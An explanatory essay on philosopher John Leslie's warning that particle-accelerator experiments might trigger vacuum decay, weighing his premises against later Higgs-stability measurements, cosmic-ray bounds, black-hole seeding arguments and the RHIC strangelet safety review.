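# John Leslie on high-energy physics experiments and vacuum metastability as extinction risks

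## Leslie's warning and the physics it rests on

John Leslie, born in 1940, is a Canadian philosopher and professor emeritus at the University of Guelph. He has written mainly about cosmology and why the universe exists, and since the late 1980s also about human extinction. His book *The End of the World* (1996) surveys ways humanity might die out, from disease to experiments in high-energy physics. He worried that such experiments might cause what he called a "vacuum metastability disaster". Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough particle collision might tip a tiny region of space into a lower state, which would then spread outward at nearly the speed of light, destroying whatever it met.

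Physicists had discussed the idea since the early 1980s, before Leslie took it up. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) judged the chance of an accelerator setting off such a change negligible, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have long collided at higher energies than accelerators reach. Leslie doubted that this reasoning would still hold for experiments in a later century.

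The vacuum was one of many risks Leslie listed in *The End of the World*. Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford engineer, reproduced the list in his review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). An "all-destroying phase transition" is seventh among nine man-made disasters that people often overlook, just after the making of a new big bang in a laboratory. John Allemang, who reviewed the book for Quill and Quire, confirms that Leslie had particle accelerators and metastable vacuums in mind, and found these pages among the murkiest in the book. Bracewell also quotes Leslie's overall estimate that humanity has perhaps a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries. In a newspaper article, *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie put the risk of extinction over that period at 40 per cent. Neither estimate is specific to the vacuum, and Leslie seems never to have given a separate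 one for it in his articles.

In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) concluded that germ warfare was the most likely cause of human extinction, and allowed that the vacuum danger "may even be illusory".

### The ball in the hollow

In quantum physics the vacuum is the state of space with no particles in it, but it still contains fields and can hold energy. Some of these may be scalar fields, which have a strength at each point but no direction. A magnetic field does have a direction, which is why a compass needle turns in it. Leslie wrote that people would not notice a scalar field with the same strength everywhere, any more than fish on the ocean floor notice the pressure of the water. Yet the properties of every atom would depend on it.

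He pictured the field as a ball in a hollow on a hillside. After a light push, the ball rolls back. A hard knock sends it over the rim, and it rolls down to the valley, giving up energy. Physicists call a vacuum metastable, or false, if it is stable against small disturbances but a state of lower energy exists. The vacuum may instead be fully stable, like a ball already at the bottom of the valley.

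In 2002 Leslie still thought it possible that scalar fields were "entirely fictitious". Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the big accelerator near Geneva, removed that doubt in 2012 when they found the Higgs boson, the particle that belongs to the Higgs field, which is a scalar field. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* still explains the danger with a boulder in the higher of two valleys, but the boulder now represents the Higgs field.

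The ball analogy is misleading in one respect, because a knock moves the whole ball, whereas a field extends through all of space. An experiment could at most shift the field in a very small region, creating a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. Most such bubbles would vanish immediately.

The reason lies in how energy changes with size. Inside the bubble the field has dropped to the valley, which releases energy in proportion to the volume. At the bubble's wall the field has to pass over the hill between the two states, which costs energy in proportion to the area. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, give the sum of the two for a bubble with a thin wall, at rest, with gravity left out. If R is the radius, σ the energy per unit area of the wall, and ΔV the difference in energy density between the two vacuums, then

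E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV

In units where σ and ΔV both equal 1, forming a bubble of radius 1 takes about 8.4 units of energy, and forming one of radius 2 takes about 16.8. At radius 3, the net energy needed is back to zero. At radius 4, the drop to the valley releases 67 units more than the wall takes up. The energy needed is highest where the slope of the curve, 8πRσ − 4πR²ΔV, is zero, which is at R = 2σ/ΔV.

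Below this radius, a bubble loses energy by shrinking, so the tension in its wall makes it collapse. Above it, a bubble loses energy by growing, and it keeps growing because the volume's contribution to the energy increasingly outweighs the wall's as the radius increases. The critical bubble, the smallest that grows instead of collapsing, is at the peak of the energy curve, and creating one takes an energy of (16π/3)σ³/ΔV².

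A false vacuum can also decay spontaneously. Quantum theory lets a field tunnel through the energy barrier instead of going over it. The bubble then appears with radius R = 3σ/ΔV, at which its total energy is zero, so energy is conserved. Coleman and De Luccia write the decay rate per unit of volume and time as A·exp(−B/ħ), where in the simplest case B = 27π²σ⁴/(2ΔV³). Because B is in the exponent, a modest increase in the wall's energy per unit area, σ, can enormously lengthen the life of a false vacuum, and a universe in one might last far longer than the stars. Leslie did not dispute this. He feared that an experiment might supply enough energy to push the field over the barrier in a vacuum that would otherwise have lasted.

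Coleman and De Luccia were mainly interested in gravity, and their best-known result concerns the inside of the bubble. They took the energy density of present-day space to be zero. The new vacuum has a lower energy density, which is therefore negative, and space filled with negative energy density expands and then contracts. The contraction would be harmless in an idealised bubble, but they showed that in a real one small irregularities in the field grow as space contracts and cause a gravitational collapse like the end of a universe. The collapse takes "microseconds or less". For an energy density of one GeV to the fourth power (the GeV is a unit of energy used in particle physics, and a proton at rest has about 0.94 GeV), the length that determines the collapse time is 0.8 kilometres, which light crosses in under three microseconds. In the theories physicists usually consider, the density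 is greater and the collapse time shorter.

Before this result, one could hope that the new vacuum, though fatal to atoms as we know them, might in time support some other chemistry and even happy creatures of some other kind. The authors remarked, with evident gloom, that they had now ruled this out. The collapse inside the bubble would not save anyone outside it. The wall's positive energy cancels the negative energy within, so the bubble's total energy stays at zero and gravity neither slows the outer edge nor speeds it up.

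The proof relies on the thin-wall approximation, which holds when the energy difference between the two vacuums is small. It also assumes that bubbles are spherical, which the authors thought likely but could not prove once gravity was included. Astronomers have learned since 1998 that the energy density of space is slightly above zero, but this correction hardly affects the proof, because any sizeable drop would still end below zero.

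### The argument, premise by premise

Leslie never laid his case out in steps. The steps below are drawn from the two newspaper articles and a longer, more technical one, *Anthropic Prediction*, published in the journal *Philosophia* in 1994. He seems to have written it about two years earlier.

1. A field that is only metastable may fill the whole of space. Leslie offered this in 2002 as a possibility and no more.
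2. A violent enough disturbance in one place could start a bubble that grows without limit. In 1996 Leslie imagined "some future physicist's nice new accelerator" giving the field the necessary shove.
3. The only conditions known to be safe are those that colliding cosmic rays have already produced. In the 2002 article these mark the line that experimenters would have to cross.
4. Experimenters may one day cross it. Leslie cited physicists who expected this within about two centuries, and the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg on a way of reaching energies far beyond any cosmic ray.
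5. The physics is so difficult that perhaps only the experiment itself could prove that there was no risk.
6. The loss would be total. A bubble would take the planet, then the galaxy, then the galaxies nearby, and people who had moved into space would die with the rest.

From these he concluded that the authorities should enforce caution in such experiments and not leave it to advice.

In the *Philosophia* article, Leslie supported the first premise with a rule from the physicists John Ellis, Andrei Linde and Marc Sher. Under this rule, which assumes the standard model of particle physics, the vacuum is metastable if the mass of the top quark exceeds 95 GeV plus six tenths of the mass of the Higgs boson. Nobody had yet found either particle. Leslie thought the Higgs boson might be under 50 GeV, which would put the threshold below 125 GeV, and that the top quark might be as heavy as 160 GeV.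 If those guesses were right, we would be living in a false vacuum. He added that if a supersymmetric theory, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, were correct instead, there would be too many unknown quantities to set any limit.

Leslie wrote most about the third premise in 1994, when he argued that experimenters should stay well below the energies of cosmic-ray collisions, not merely below them. One of his reasons was a selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Nobody can find a disastrous collision in their own past, since the bubble would have prevented them from existing. We would therefore see a clean record even if most regions of space as large and old as ours had suffered such a disaster. Leslie complained that those who had calculated the risk had overlooked this. He also speculated that the same effect might explain why astronomers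 detect no other civilisations. Perhaps almost all of them soon perform the fatal experiment, and no one survives within sight of it. No evidence supports this speculation, but his complaint about the record is fair. It shows that our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but not that the collisions are dangerous.

His other reason follows from the idea of a critical bubble. If size determines whether a bubble grows, then the outcome of a collision depends on more than its energy, and two collisions of equal energy may have different results. Because an accelerator packs many collisions into a small space, further particles might arrive in time to enlarge a bubble that would otherwise have shrunk. A bubble just short of the critical size might also tunnel the rest of the way. Leslie took these possibilities from a review by Sher, who thought them unlikely but observed that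 a single event would be enough. Leslie also saw that a bubble made in a very violent collision might start out too small and collapse, in which case very high energies would be less dangerous than they sound.

The evidence for the fourth premise is thin, and most of it consists of remarks by eminent physicists. In 1994 Leslie relied on Leon Lederman and David Schramm, who thought that physicists might match the most energetic cosmic rays before 2100, given a radically different technology. He also mentioned proposals for wake-field accelerators with fields 10,000 times stronger than those then in use, and the possibility of repeatedly doubling a laser beam's frequency without great losses, though he admitted that existing frequency-doubling crystals would not work for this. In 2002 he cited Weinberg, who had written of using lasers to drive single particles to the Planck energy, about 10^19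 GeV, where the quantum effects of gravity become strong. This is about two billion joules, roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol and a small amount for a power station. The comparison with a petrol tank understates the difficulty, which is getting all of that energy into one particle.

Leslie's wording also became more careful between 1996 and 2002. In the 1996 article he wrote of "the energies needed" for a disaster, as if physicists knew that a threshold existed and lay a little above cosmic-ray energies, which they did not. In the 2002 article he claimed only that nobody has a guarantee of safety beyond cosmic-ray energies.

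The fifth premise matters because, if Leslie is right, the only way to test for the danger is to run the experiment that might cause it. He had grounds for doubting that theory could settle the question instead: Sher, in a review citing 465 other papers, warned that new findings might make them all obsolete. But the premise overstates what an experiment could show. Vacuum decay is a matter of chance, so a run that ends without disaster shows only that those particular collisions didn't trigger it. Such a run would lower the estimated risk, much as the cosmic-ray record does, but it would not prove the next run safe. This may be why Leslie wrote "perhaps". It would be more accurate to say that above cosmic-ray energies there is only theory to go on until someone takes the risk.

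The sixth premise needs a small correction. Leslie described people in spaceships seeing the bubble a few seconds before it overtakes them. They would see nothing, because the wall moves at practically the speed of light almost from the start, and any light that could warn them would arrive with it. The physicist Manu Paranjape, writing for Cambridge University Press, repeats Coleman's remark that there would not be time for a single neuron to fire. The argument still holds, because distance would not protect a settlement from the bubble as it would from most other dangers on Leslie's list.

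### From restraint to enforcement

Leslie's call for enforcement was a reply to Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had been Hut's co-author in 1983. Rees returned to the subject in a section of his popular book *Before the Beginning* headed "Premature Apocalypse?", where he wrote that caution "should surely be urged (if not enforced)". Leslie reviewed the book for the *London Review of Books*. His review, *Fine-Tuned for Life*, noted that the highest energies physicists can produce are trillions of times below those of the Big Bang. Four years later, in 2002, he quoted Rees's sentence and went further, saying he would be "all for enforcement".

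Leslie wrote in the same article that the process "could not begin tomorrow or even during the next decade", because accelerators were still short of cosmic-ray energies by a factor of perhaps several million. A rule set at his limit would not have affected any machine then running or under construction. He did not say who should enforce it or at what energy it should take effect, though his phrase from the early 1990s, "well below" the cosmic rays, suggests a rough threshold.

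Euronews (2018) reported that in a later book Rees still gave the uncertainty about vacuum decay as a reason for physicists to proceed with care. In the same report, the cosmologist Katie Mack replied that physicists know of no way for a particle experiment to reach the required energies, and do not yet know whether vacuum decay is possible.

Leslie's view changed more than Rees's did. In the *Philosophia* article he had looked to scientists to restrain themselves, because they could follow the reasoning. He had also ranked the danger far higher. He wrote that nuclear war, pollution and deadly viruses would all leave survivors who could rebuild the population, so "one might judge" that the main risk of irrevocable doom lay in the vacuum. Brandon Carter, the cosmologist who first thought of the doomsday argument (the argument that we should expect extinction sooner because we would be unusually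 early in human history if humans lasted very long), wrote to Leslie that, with so many more obvious dangers about, the vacuum did not add significantly to his alarm. Leslie answered that one can shrug off a nuclear war on the ground that somebody would survive it, but that nobody would survive a vacuum disaster.

By 1996 Leslie was treating vacuum metastability as one of several "exotic dangers", alongside a disaster in which a lump of quark matter consumes the Earth. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he lists it among many threats, after nanotechnology and the replacement of humans by computers. In 2002 he listed germ warfare first.

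Leslie did not explain the change, but biology probably had more to do with it than physics. The old ranking depended on the belief that a virus always leaves survivors. In 1996 he could still cite myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. The 2002 article ends with a genetically modified mousepox that Australian researchers had recently created by mistake and that had killed every mouse it infected.

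## Whether a particle collision could set off vacuum decay

Leslie's first premise, that a metastable field may fill all of space, was little more than a guess when he made it. The Higgs field is now the obvious candidate, and physicists have measured most of what they need to judge whether it is metastable.

### Whether the Higgs vacuum is metastable

The rule that Leslie borrowed in 1994 depends on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, which he had to guess. Both turned out to be heavier than he guessed, at about 125 and 172.5 GeV respectively. With the measured Higgs mass, the rule gives a threshold of about 170 GeV for the top quark's mass. The measured top quark mass is two or three GeV above that, so Leslie's conclusion may well still be right.

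Modern calculations start from the energy density of the Higgs field, which for a strong field is close to

V(h) ≈ λ(h)·h⁴/4

Here h is the strength of the field, which physicists give in GeV, and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. The mass of the Higgs boson fixes λ at the energies of present experiments, where it is positive. But λ changes with h because of the quantum effects of other particles, and the top quark, the heaviest of them, lowers it. If λ drops below zero, so does the energy density, and there is a valley deeper than ours beyond the hill. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that λ in the standard model crosses zero near 10^10 GeV, about forty million times the field's present strength. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) puts the crossing at about 5 × 10^11 GeV, so the scale is uncertain.

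Whether λ crosses zero depends mainly on the top quark's mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force. The Higgs mass hardly matters now, since it would have to be 24 standard deviations above the measured value to make the vacuum stable. For the top quark, Hiller and colleagues compare three world averages. The first, based on the rate at which collisions produce top quarks, is 1.9 standard deviations from stability. The second, based on fitting simulations to the quark's decay products, has a much smaller stated error and is 5.1 standard deviations from stability. The third uses a different definition of the mass and is so imprecise that it is only 0.7 standard deviations from stability. Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations before they call a result established, so whether instability counts as established depends on which average one trusts. *Top-Quark Physics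 after Evidence for Toponium* gives newer figures that leave the question just as open. The vacuum is stable if the top quark is lighter than 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, and the current world average is within about one standard deviation of that limit.

Hiller and colleagues estimate that errors two to three times smaller would settle the question, at least within the standard model. They expect some progress from the upgraded LHC, which CERN shut down for the upgrade in June 2026 and plans to restart in 2030 (Conover 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). A future electron-positron collider could measure the top quark's mass precisely enough.

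The larger doubt, which better measurements would not remove, is whether the standard model still holds at energies nearly a million times higher than the LHC's. An undiscovered scalar field that interacts with the Higgs field could keep λ positive, and Hiller and colleagues find that its particle might be as light as 1 TeV. In the simplest supersymmetric theory, other forces fix λ and the top quark cannot drive it negative, though the theory's additional fields can create other deep valleys. Leslie had expressed the same reservation about supersymmetry. New physics could also make metastability more likely. The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance of a metastable Higgs vacuum at 70 per cent and the chance that our vacuum is metastable in some way at about 90 per cent. Theّ second figure is higher because string theory and similar ideas imply a great many vacua, and ours is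 unlikely to be the lowest.

Other physicists are less sure. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues approached 105 researchers and received 20 replies. The mean probability given for a metastable vacuum was 45.6 per cent, but answers varied widely. Seven respondents chose between 70 and 95 per cent, because the standard model predicts metastability. Seven chose 10 per cent or less, many because they expect the standard model to fail at the energies involved. The other six answered 50 per cent, often to mean that nobody can know. Stone and colleagues accept that so few replies cannot represent the profession. Some of those who declined feared that the press would take the results as a warning about present-day experiments.

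A metastable Higgs vacuum would be no cause for alarm if nothing triggered its decay. Scientific American reports a 2017 calculation that put the odds of a bubble of decayed vacuum having reached us by now at one in 10^606, and a 2024 update that lowered them to one in 10^868. Spontaneous decay may be even rarer than that. In the simplified model of *Cosmic Lockdown* (2025), a field's contact with other fields strongly suppresses tunnelling, although Nield (2026), in *The Universe Seems to Be Stuck in Place*, quotes the cosmologist David Wands as saying that applying the idea to the Higgs field will take more realistic models. These results don't address Leslie's concern, which was that someone might trigger the decay.

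### What cosmic rays have already tested

Leslie's third premise is that particle collisions are known to be safe only up to the energies cosmic rays have reached. That limit depends on which cosmic-ray collisions one counts.

Cosmic rays constantly strike the Earth's atmosphere. When a fast particle hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, because momentum has to be conserved. The energy available for the collision is √(2Em), where E is the energy of the ray and m is the proton's rest energy. The most energetic ray ever detected had about 3 × 10^11 GeV, which gives √(2 × 3 × 10^11 × 0.94), or about 750,000 GeV. This is 750 TeV, about 55 times the LHC's 13.6 TeV. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut rounds the figure up to 1,000 TeV and thinks that accelerators could pass it later this century.

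Two cosmic rays that collide head-on lose no energy in this way. Nobody has observed such a collision, so physicists have to calculate how many there have been. Hut and Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10^5 collisions at 10^11 GeV or more had taken place in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a bubble could already have reached us.

*Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia 2023) uses observed cosmic rays to calculate how the number of collisions between them falls with energy. The density of rays above an energy E falls roughly as 1/E². Each collision needs two rays, so the number of collisions depends on the density squared, which falls as 1/E⁴. The chance that two rays interact when they meet falls as another 1/E², so the number of collisions falls as 1/E⁶, and doubling the energy divides it by 64. If there were 10^5 collisions at 10^11 GeV, the expected number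 would fall to one at about 7 × 10^11 GeV. This overestimates the number of collisions, because the observed density of rays falls faster than 1/E² at the highest energies.

| Collision | Energy in GeV | Compared with the LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Two protons in the LHC | 1.36 × 10^4 | 1 |
| Most energetic known ray, hitting a proton at rest | 7.5 × 10^5 | 55 |
| Two of the most energetic rays, head-on | 10^11 | 7 million |
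| Planck energy | 10^19 | 700 trillion |

In 2002 Leslie estimated that cosmic rays exceeded accelerators in collision energy by a factor of perhaps "several million". That is about right if one compares the LHC with head-on collisions between cosmic rays, but collisions in the accelerators of 2002 barely exceeded 1 TeV, so the factor then was tens of millions. If one counts only cosmic-ray collisions in the atmosphere, the factor today is just 55, and physicists might close that gap within decades. Leslie's fourth premise is that experimenters may one day go beyond what nature has tested. Whether that prospect is fairly near or very remote depends on whether one accepts calculations of how many head-on collisions have occurred, since nobody has observed any.

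There is good reason to accept it, since Strumia argues that the usual estimate of the number of cosmic-ray collisions is far too low. That estimate assumes the rays are spread evenly through space, but they collide more often where they are crowded near their sources. Astronomers have not identified these sources. If they are regions the size of a galaxy, the number of collisions rises by a factor of about a million. If they are magnetars, neutron stars with extremely strong magnetic fields, the factor could be as high as 10^59. Collisions well above 10^11 GeV would then have happened too. Leslie's objection that only survivors can look at the record applies to all these counts, however large.

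Hut and Rees had considered only elementary particles. In a talk published in 1984, Hut extended their argument to heavy nuclei and again found no reason to worry. He still wanted to know what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of, so that he could sharpen the limits. Their composition remains unclear, and Strumia describes it as intermediate between protons and nuclei.

Leslie was right that known natural collisions have not tested the vacuum at every energy up to the Planck energy. The untested range starts at 10^11 GeV, or somewhat higher if the sources are compact, and spans up to eight powers of ten. The early universe may have been hot enough to cover some of this range, but the direct evidence for its temperature goes only as far as a few thousandths of a GeV.

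### Why a harder collision is not enough

Leslie's second premise was that a large enough disturbance would push the field over the barrier that holds it in place. For the Higgs field, this takes surprisingly little energy. If the top of the barrier is at 10^10 GeV, Strumia calculates that the critical bubble needs about 500 joules (3 × 10^12 GeV), which is what a 50-kilogram weight gains in falling one metre. That is thirty times the energy of the collisions that Hut and Rees counted, but three million times less than the Planck energy, which Leslie hoped nobody would reach with lasers. If energy were all that mattered, collisions would become dangerous not far above the cosmic-ray limit.

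It isn't all that matters, because the energy also has to take the right form. Inside the bubble the Higgs field must be past the top of the hill, and over a large enough region for the volume to win against the wall. Strumia works out how many Higgs quanta, or single particles' worth of the field, such a region contains:

N ≈ 4π/|λ| ≈ 1,000

These quanta have to overlap and move in step, as in a smooth wave, and each needs an energy of around 10^9 GeV. Giving each one more energy does not reduce the number required.

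Two colliding particles will almost never turn into a thousand in one particular arrangement. A simplified calculation that ignores the forces between the quanta shows how unlikely this is. The overlap between empty space and a smooth wave containing N quanta on average is e^(−N), which is about 10^−434 for N = 1,000. Starting with two quanta instead of none multiplies this by N²/2, or half a million, but the result is still negligible.

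Strumia estimates that fewer than e^160 cosmic-ray collisions, or about 10^69, have occurred at the relevant energies, even if their sources are as crowded as possible. If the chance that a single collision starts a bubble really is e^(−1000), the chance that any of them did so is at most about one in 10^365. This explains our survival without luck, and the same reasoning applies to an accelerator that collides particles two at a time.

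With the forces included, the calculation is much harder. The physicist Mikhail Voloshin did it in the 1990s for bubbles with thin walls. In his account, the collision makes a bubble below the critical size, which then tunnels past that size. Leslie had taken this possibility from Sher's review. Voloshin found that as the collision energy rises, the tunnelling becomes easier but making the first bubble becomes harder. The exponent B in the formula for spontaneous decay falls to 16 per cent of its usual value when the energy reaches that of the critical bubble, and falls no further. Strumia repeated the calculation and got the same result.

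A Higgs bubble would not have a thin wall, though, because the other valley may be far deeper than ours. For this case, Strumia relies partly on a 1997 computation by Kuznetsov and Tinyakov for a similar field, in which almost all the suppression remained, and partly on simplified calculations that show no reduction. Strumia admits that the simplified calculations cannot capture the full problem.

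Some physicists also suggested that producing many Higgs bosons at once might be easy, an effect they called "Higgsplosion". The number of ways to produce N bosons grows as N!, the product of all whole numbers up to N, and they argued that this growth might eventually outweigh the factors that make the process unlikely. But the approximation behind their argument fails at about the value of N where the effect would start to matter. Demidov, Farkhtdinov and Levkov used a method that still works there and found that production stays exponentially unlikely. The case that collisions between two particles are harmless to the Higgs vacuum is therefore strong, although no one has a complete proof.

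Leslie also worried that an accelerator packs many collisions into a small space. This was closer to the real difficulty than the violence of a single collision, because a bubble needs a large number of quanta together. But crowding alone would not produce a bubble. Randomly crowded particles make a fireball, and heat adds to the barrier that holds the Higgs field in place, so decay remains exponentially slow at any temperature. Deliberately preparing a thousand or more quanta in the right state is a speculative idea, far beyond the capability of any planned machine.

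Three cosmic rays may sometimes have collided at once in nature at these energies, if their sources are very compact, but Strumia finds that a thousand never have. Past survival is therefore no evidence that collisions of very many particles are safe. The case for their safety rests on theory and on how hard they are to arrange.

### Small black holes

A tiny black hole might trigger vacuum decay, even though a collision of a few particles cannot. In 2015 Ruth Gregory, Philipp Burda and Ian Moss calculated that a black hole could seed a bubble. Scientific American compares the black hole to a grain of salt dropped into water about to boil, and puts the dangerous mass at about an ounce. Large black holes have no noticeable effect, and the very smallest evaporate too soon.

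Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, explain how a black hole's size affects the chance of vacuum decay. The black hole's horizon shrinks when the bubble forms, and the exponent in the decay rate is proportional to the area lost. A very small black hole can lose so little area that decay is likely before the hole evaporates. They think the vacuum will decay if our universe contains black holes left over from the Big Bang that have shrunk to this size.

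If they are right, the higher-energy collisions that worried Leslie become a danger again. A black hole forms wherever there is enough energy in a small enough space, even if the particles are not coordinated. Two particles colliding at or above the Planck energy would be enough, and cosmic rays have not tested collisions at those energies. *Destroying the universe* estimates that accelerating a single particle to that energy with existing methods would require a straight accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

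Black holes would form at much lower energies if space had extra dimensions of the right kind. Cuspinera and colleagues found that in one such theory, black holes made in a collider could not trigger Higgs decay, but those made by cosmic rays might. This possibility is less worrying than it sounds, because cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years. If their black holes readily destroyed the vacuum, we would not expect to be here.

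Several physicists reject the whole mechanism. A small black hole is extremely hot, and Strumia argues that its heat affects the Higgs field much as any other heat does, leaving decay exponentially slow. Shkerin and Sibiryakov reached a similar conclusion in 2021, as did Geller and Telem in 2026. *Destroying the universe* gives the sceptics an 80 per cent chance of being right, though its author claims no expertise on the point. Finding a small black hole from the early universe in the last stages of evaporation would settle the dispute in the sceptics' favour, because others like it would already have shrunk through the dangerous sizes without destroying anything. Astronomers have found none so far.

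### What any technology could do

Stone and colleagues also asked their 20 respondents how likely it is that, if the vacuum is metastable, "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably make it decay. Eleven answered zero. Five answered between 90 and 100 per cent, reasoning that a sufficiently capable civilisation could do anything the laws of physics permit.

The published mean of 18.8 per cent cannot be right. The paper mentions five answers of at least 90, one of 10 and one of 50, which are enough to bring the mean of 20 replies to at least 25.5 per cent. The stated standard deviation of 42 is also too large for a mean of 18.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The individual answers are a better guide than the average, and they show a small group of experts split between "never" and "almost certainly". Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents, probably without realising it, gave low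 answers for fear of feeding public alarm about colliders.

Four of those who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would have done so already, in the hot early universe or since. This is a good argument for collisions of a few particles, but it does not work for a state that nature has never produced. Two others said that an experiment acts only locally and would not affect the Higgs vacuum. This is a weak reason, because vacuum decay always starts in a tiny region.

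*Destroying the universe* estimates a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation spanning a galaxy could trigger vacuum decay on purpose, and considers it very unlikely that this could be done with the resources of the solar system. These estimates address a much broader question than Leslie's concern with accelerators, and they do not cover any machine now running or planned.

For the Higgs field, Leslie therefore set the energy limit in the wrong place. A rule that kept every collision well below 10^11 GeV would forbid some collisions that are almost certainly harmless. It would also fail to exclude the one kind of state that is dangerous according to theory, in which each quantum needs only about a hundredth of that energy.

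Leslie's argument also covered fields other than the Higgs. An unknown field might have two vacua of nearly equal energy. Voloshin's thin-wall result would then hold, and raising the collision energy would make decay more likely, up to a point. If B were 500, for example, the suppression factor would be about 10^−217 for spontaneous decay and about 10^−35 at the most favourable collision energy. Even at that energy, a collision would almost never trigger decay. Nobody knows whether such a field exists, or whether its critical energy would lie in the range that cosmic rays have tested.

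## The safety reviews of the RHIC and LHC colliders

The collider scare that reached the newspapers in 1999 was mostly about quark matter, another danger Leslie had discussed. In his February 1996 article, he had described a lump of quark matter from some new accelerator that "changes all that it touches into more of itself" until it has consumed the Earth. He admitted that people expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter, but thought nobody could yet be sure.

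The popular reassurance was that cosmic rays would have started such a disaster long ago if it were possible. Leslie replied that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps of quark matter, high in the atmosphere, and that these might decay before touching enough ordinary matter to grow. Lumps made in an accelerator would be surrounded by steel and concrete.

A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would grow wherever it formed and however fast it was moving. A lump of quark matter would have to survive, slow down and meet other matter before it could do harm, so it is harder to judge from natural collisions whether an experiment is safe from this second risk.

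### How a strangelet could grow

Physicists call a small lump of this kind a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so in dense matter many must occupy high-energy states. If some turn into strange quarks, a third kind, they can occupy low-energy states. But strange quarks are heavier, which adds energy, and nobody can reliably calculate which effect is larger. Edward Witten suggested in 1984 that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would still not turn into it by themselves, because many quarks would have to change at once.

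The danger depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A strangelet with equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would be neutral. Because strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them and so be positively charged. It would then repel other nuclei, gather electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom.

A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus. This would make it positive until it captured enough electrons to become negative again and absorb another nucleus. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. If nothing stopped the process, the Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

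### The alarm over RHIC

RHIC belongs to Brookhaven, a US Department of Energy laboratory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how the machine strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the bare nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring. In July 1999, shortly before RHIC was due to start, Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven. In reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Dar and colleagues thought this remark might have set off the alarm.

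Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, to review the possible disasters. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, came out in October 1999, and they revised it the following May. It treated black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets separately.

The RHIC review dismisses the risk of black holes in a few lines. A mass M squeezed into a region of size R becomes a black hole when 2GM/(Rc²) reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. The review gives 10^−22 as a generous estimate of this ratio for RHIC. The mass and size it assumes yield about 3 × 10^−33, which strengthens its case that black holes would not form.

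The RHIC safety review updated Hut and Rees's estimate of the risk of vacuum decay. About 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have taken place in our past light cone, compared with the 2 × 10^11 gold collisions planned for RHIC's ten-year life. The review therefore put the chance of a disaster below 2 × 10^−36, or below 2 × 10^−26 if only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold are counted. Leslie's point that only survivors can look at the record of past collisions weakens the support for these figures.

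By the threshold Leslie gave in 2002, though, neither RHIC nor the LHC posed a danger of vacuum decay. Two gold nuclei in RHIC have a combined energy of 40,000 GeV, and two lead nuclei in the LHC would have about 1.2 million GeV, both far below the energies of colliding cosmic rays. But the threshold doesn't rule out a danger from strangelets, which may form more easily at lower energies.

A strangelet disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, that their preferred charge be negative, and that a collision produce one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because collisions of heavy nuclei are extremely hot. They repeated a comparison of making a strangelet in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace.

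They also give a numerical estimate. At an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, each proton or neutron added to a clump made it about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark was thought to make it another five times rarer. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons, with a charge of −1, needs 22 strange quarks. Starting from a deuteron, a nucleus of two particles that forms in most collisions, this gives

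0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^−46

per collision, or about 2 × 10^−35 over RHIC's lifetime. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that a clump of ordinary particles always turns into quark matter. But it also assumes that the rule for small clumps holds for much larger ones.

### What the Moon's survival rules out

Since the theory of quark matter is incomplete, Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence in nature. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its rock directly, and both the rays and the rock contain iron. This answers much of Leslie's objection, because a strangelet that came to rest in lunar rock would have as much matter around it, and as much time to react, as one at Brookhaven.

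In RHIC two nuclei of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost motionless. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and most of the debris flies forward, so a strangelet would probably break up on the next nucleus it struck. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that a few strangelets would come from the stationary nucleus and move slowly enough to survive. They tried several versions of this assumption and settled on a reduction by a factor of a million, slightly more pessimistic than their most pessimistic version gave.

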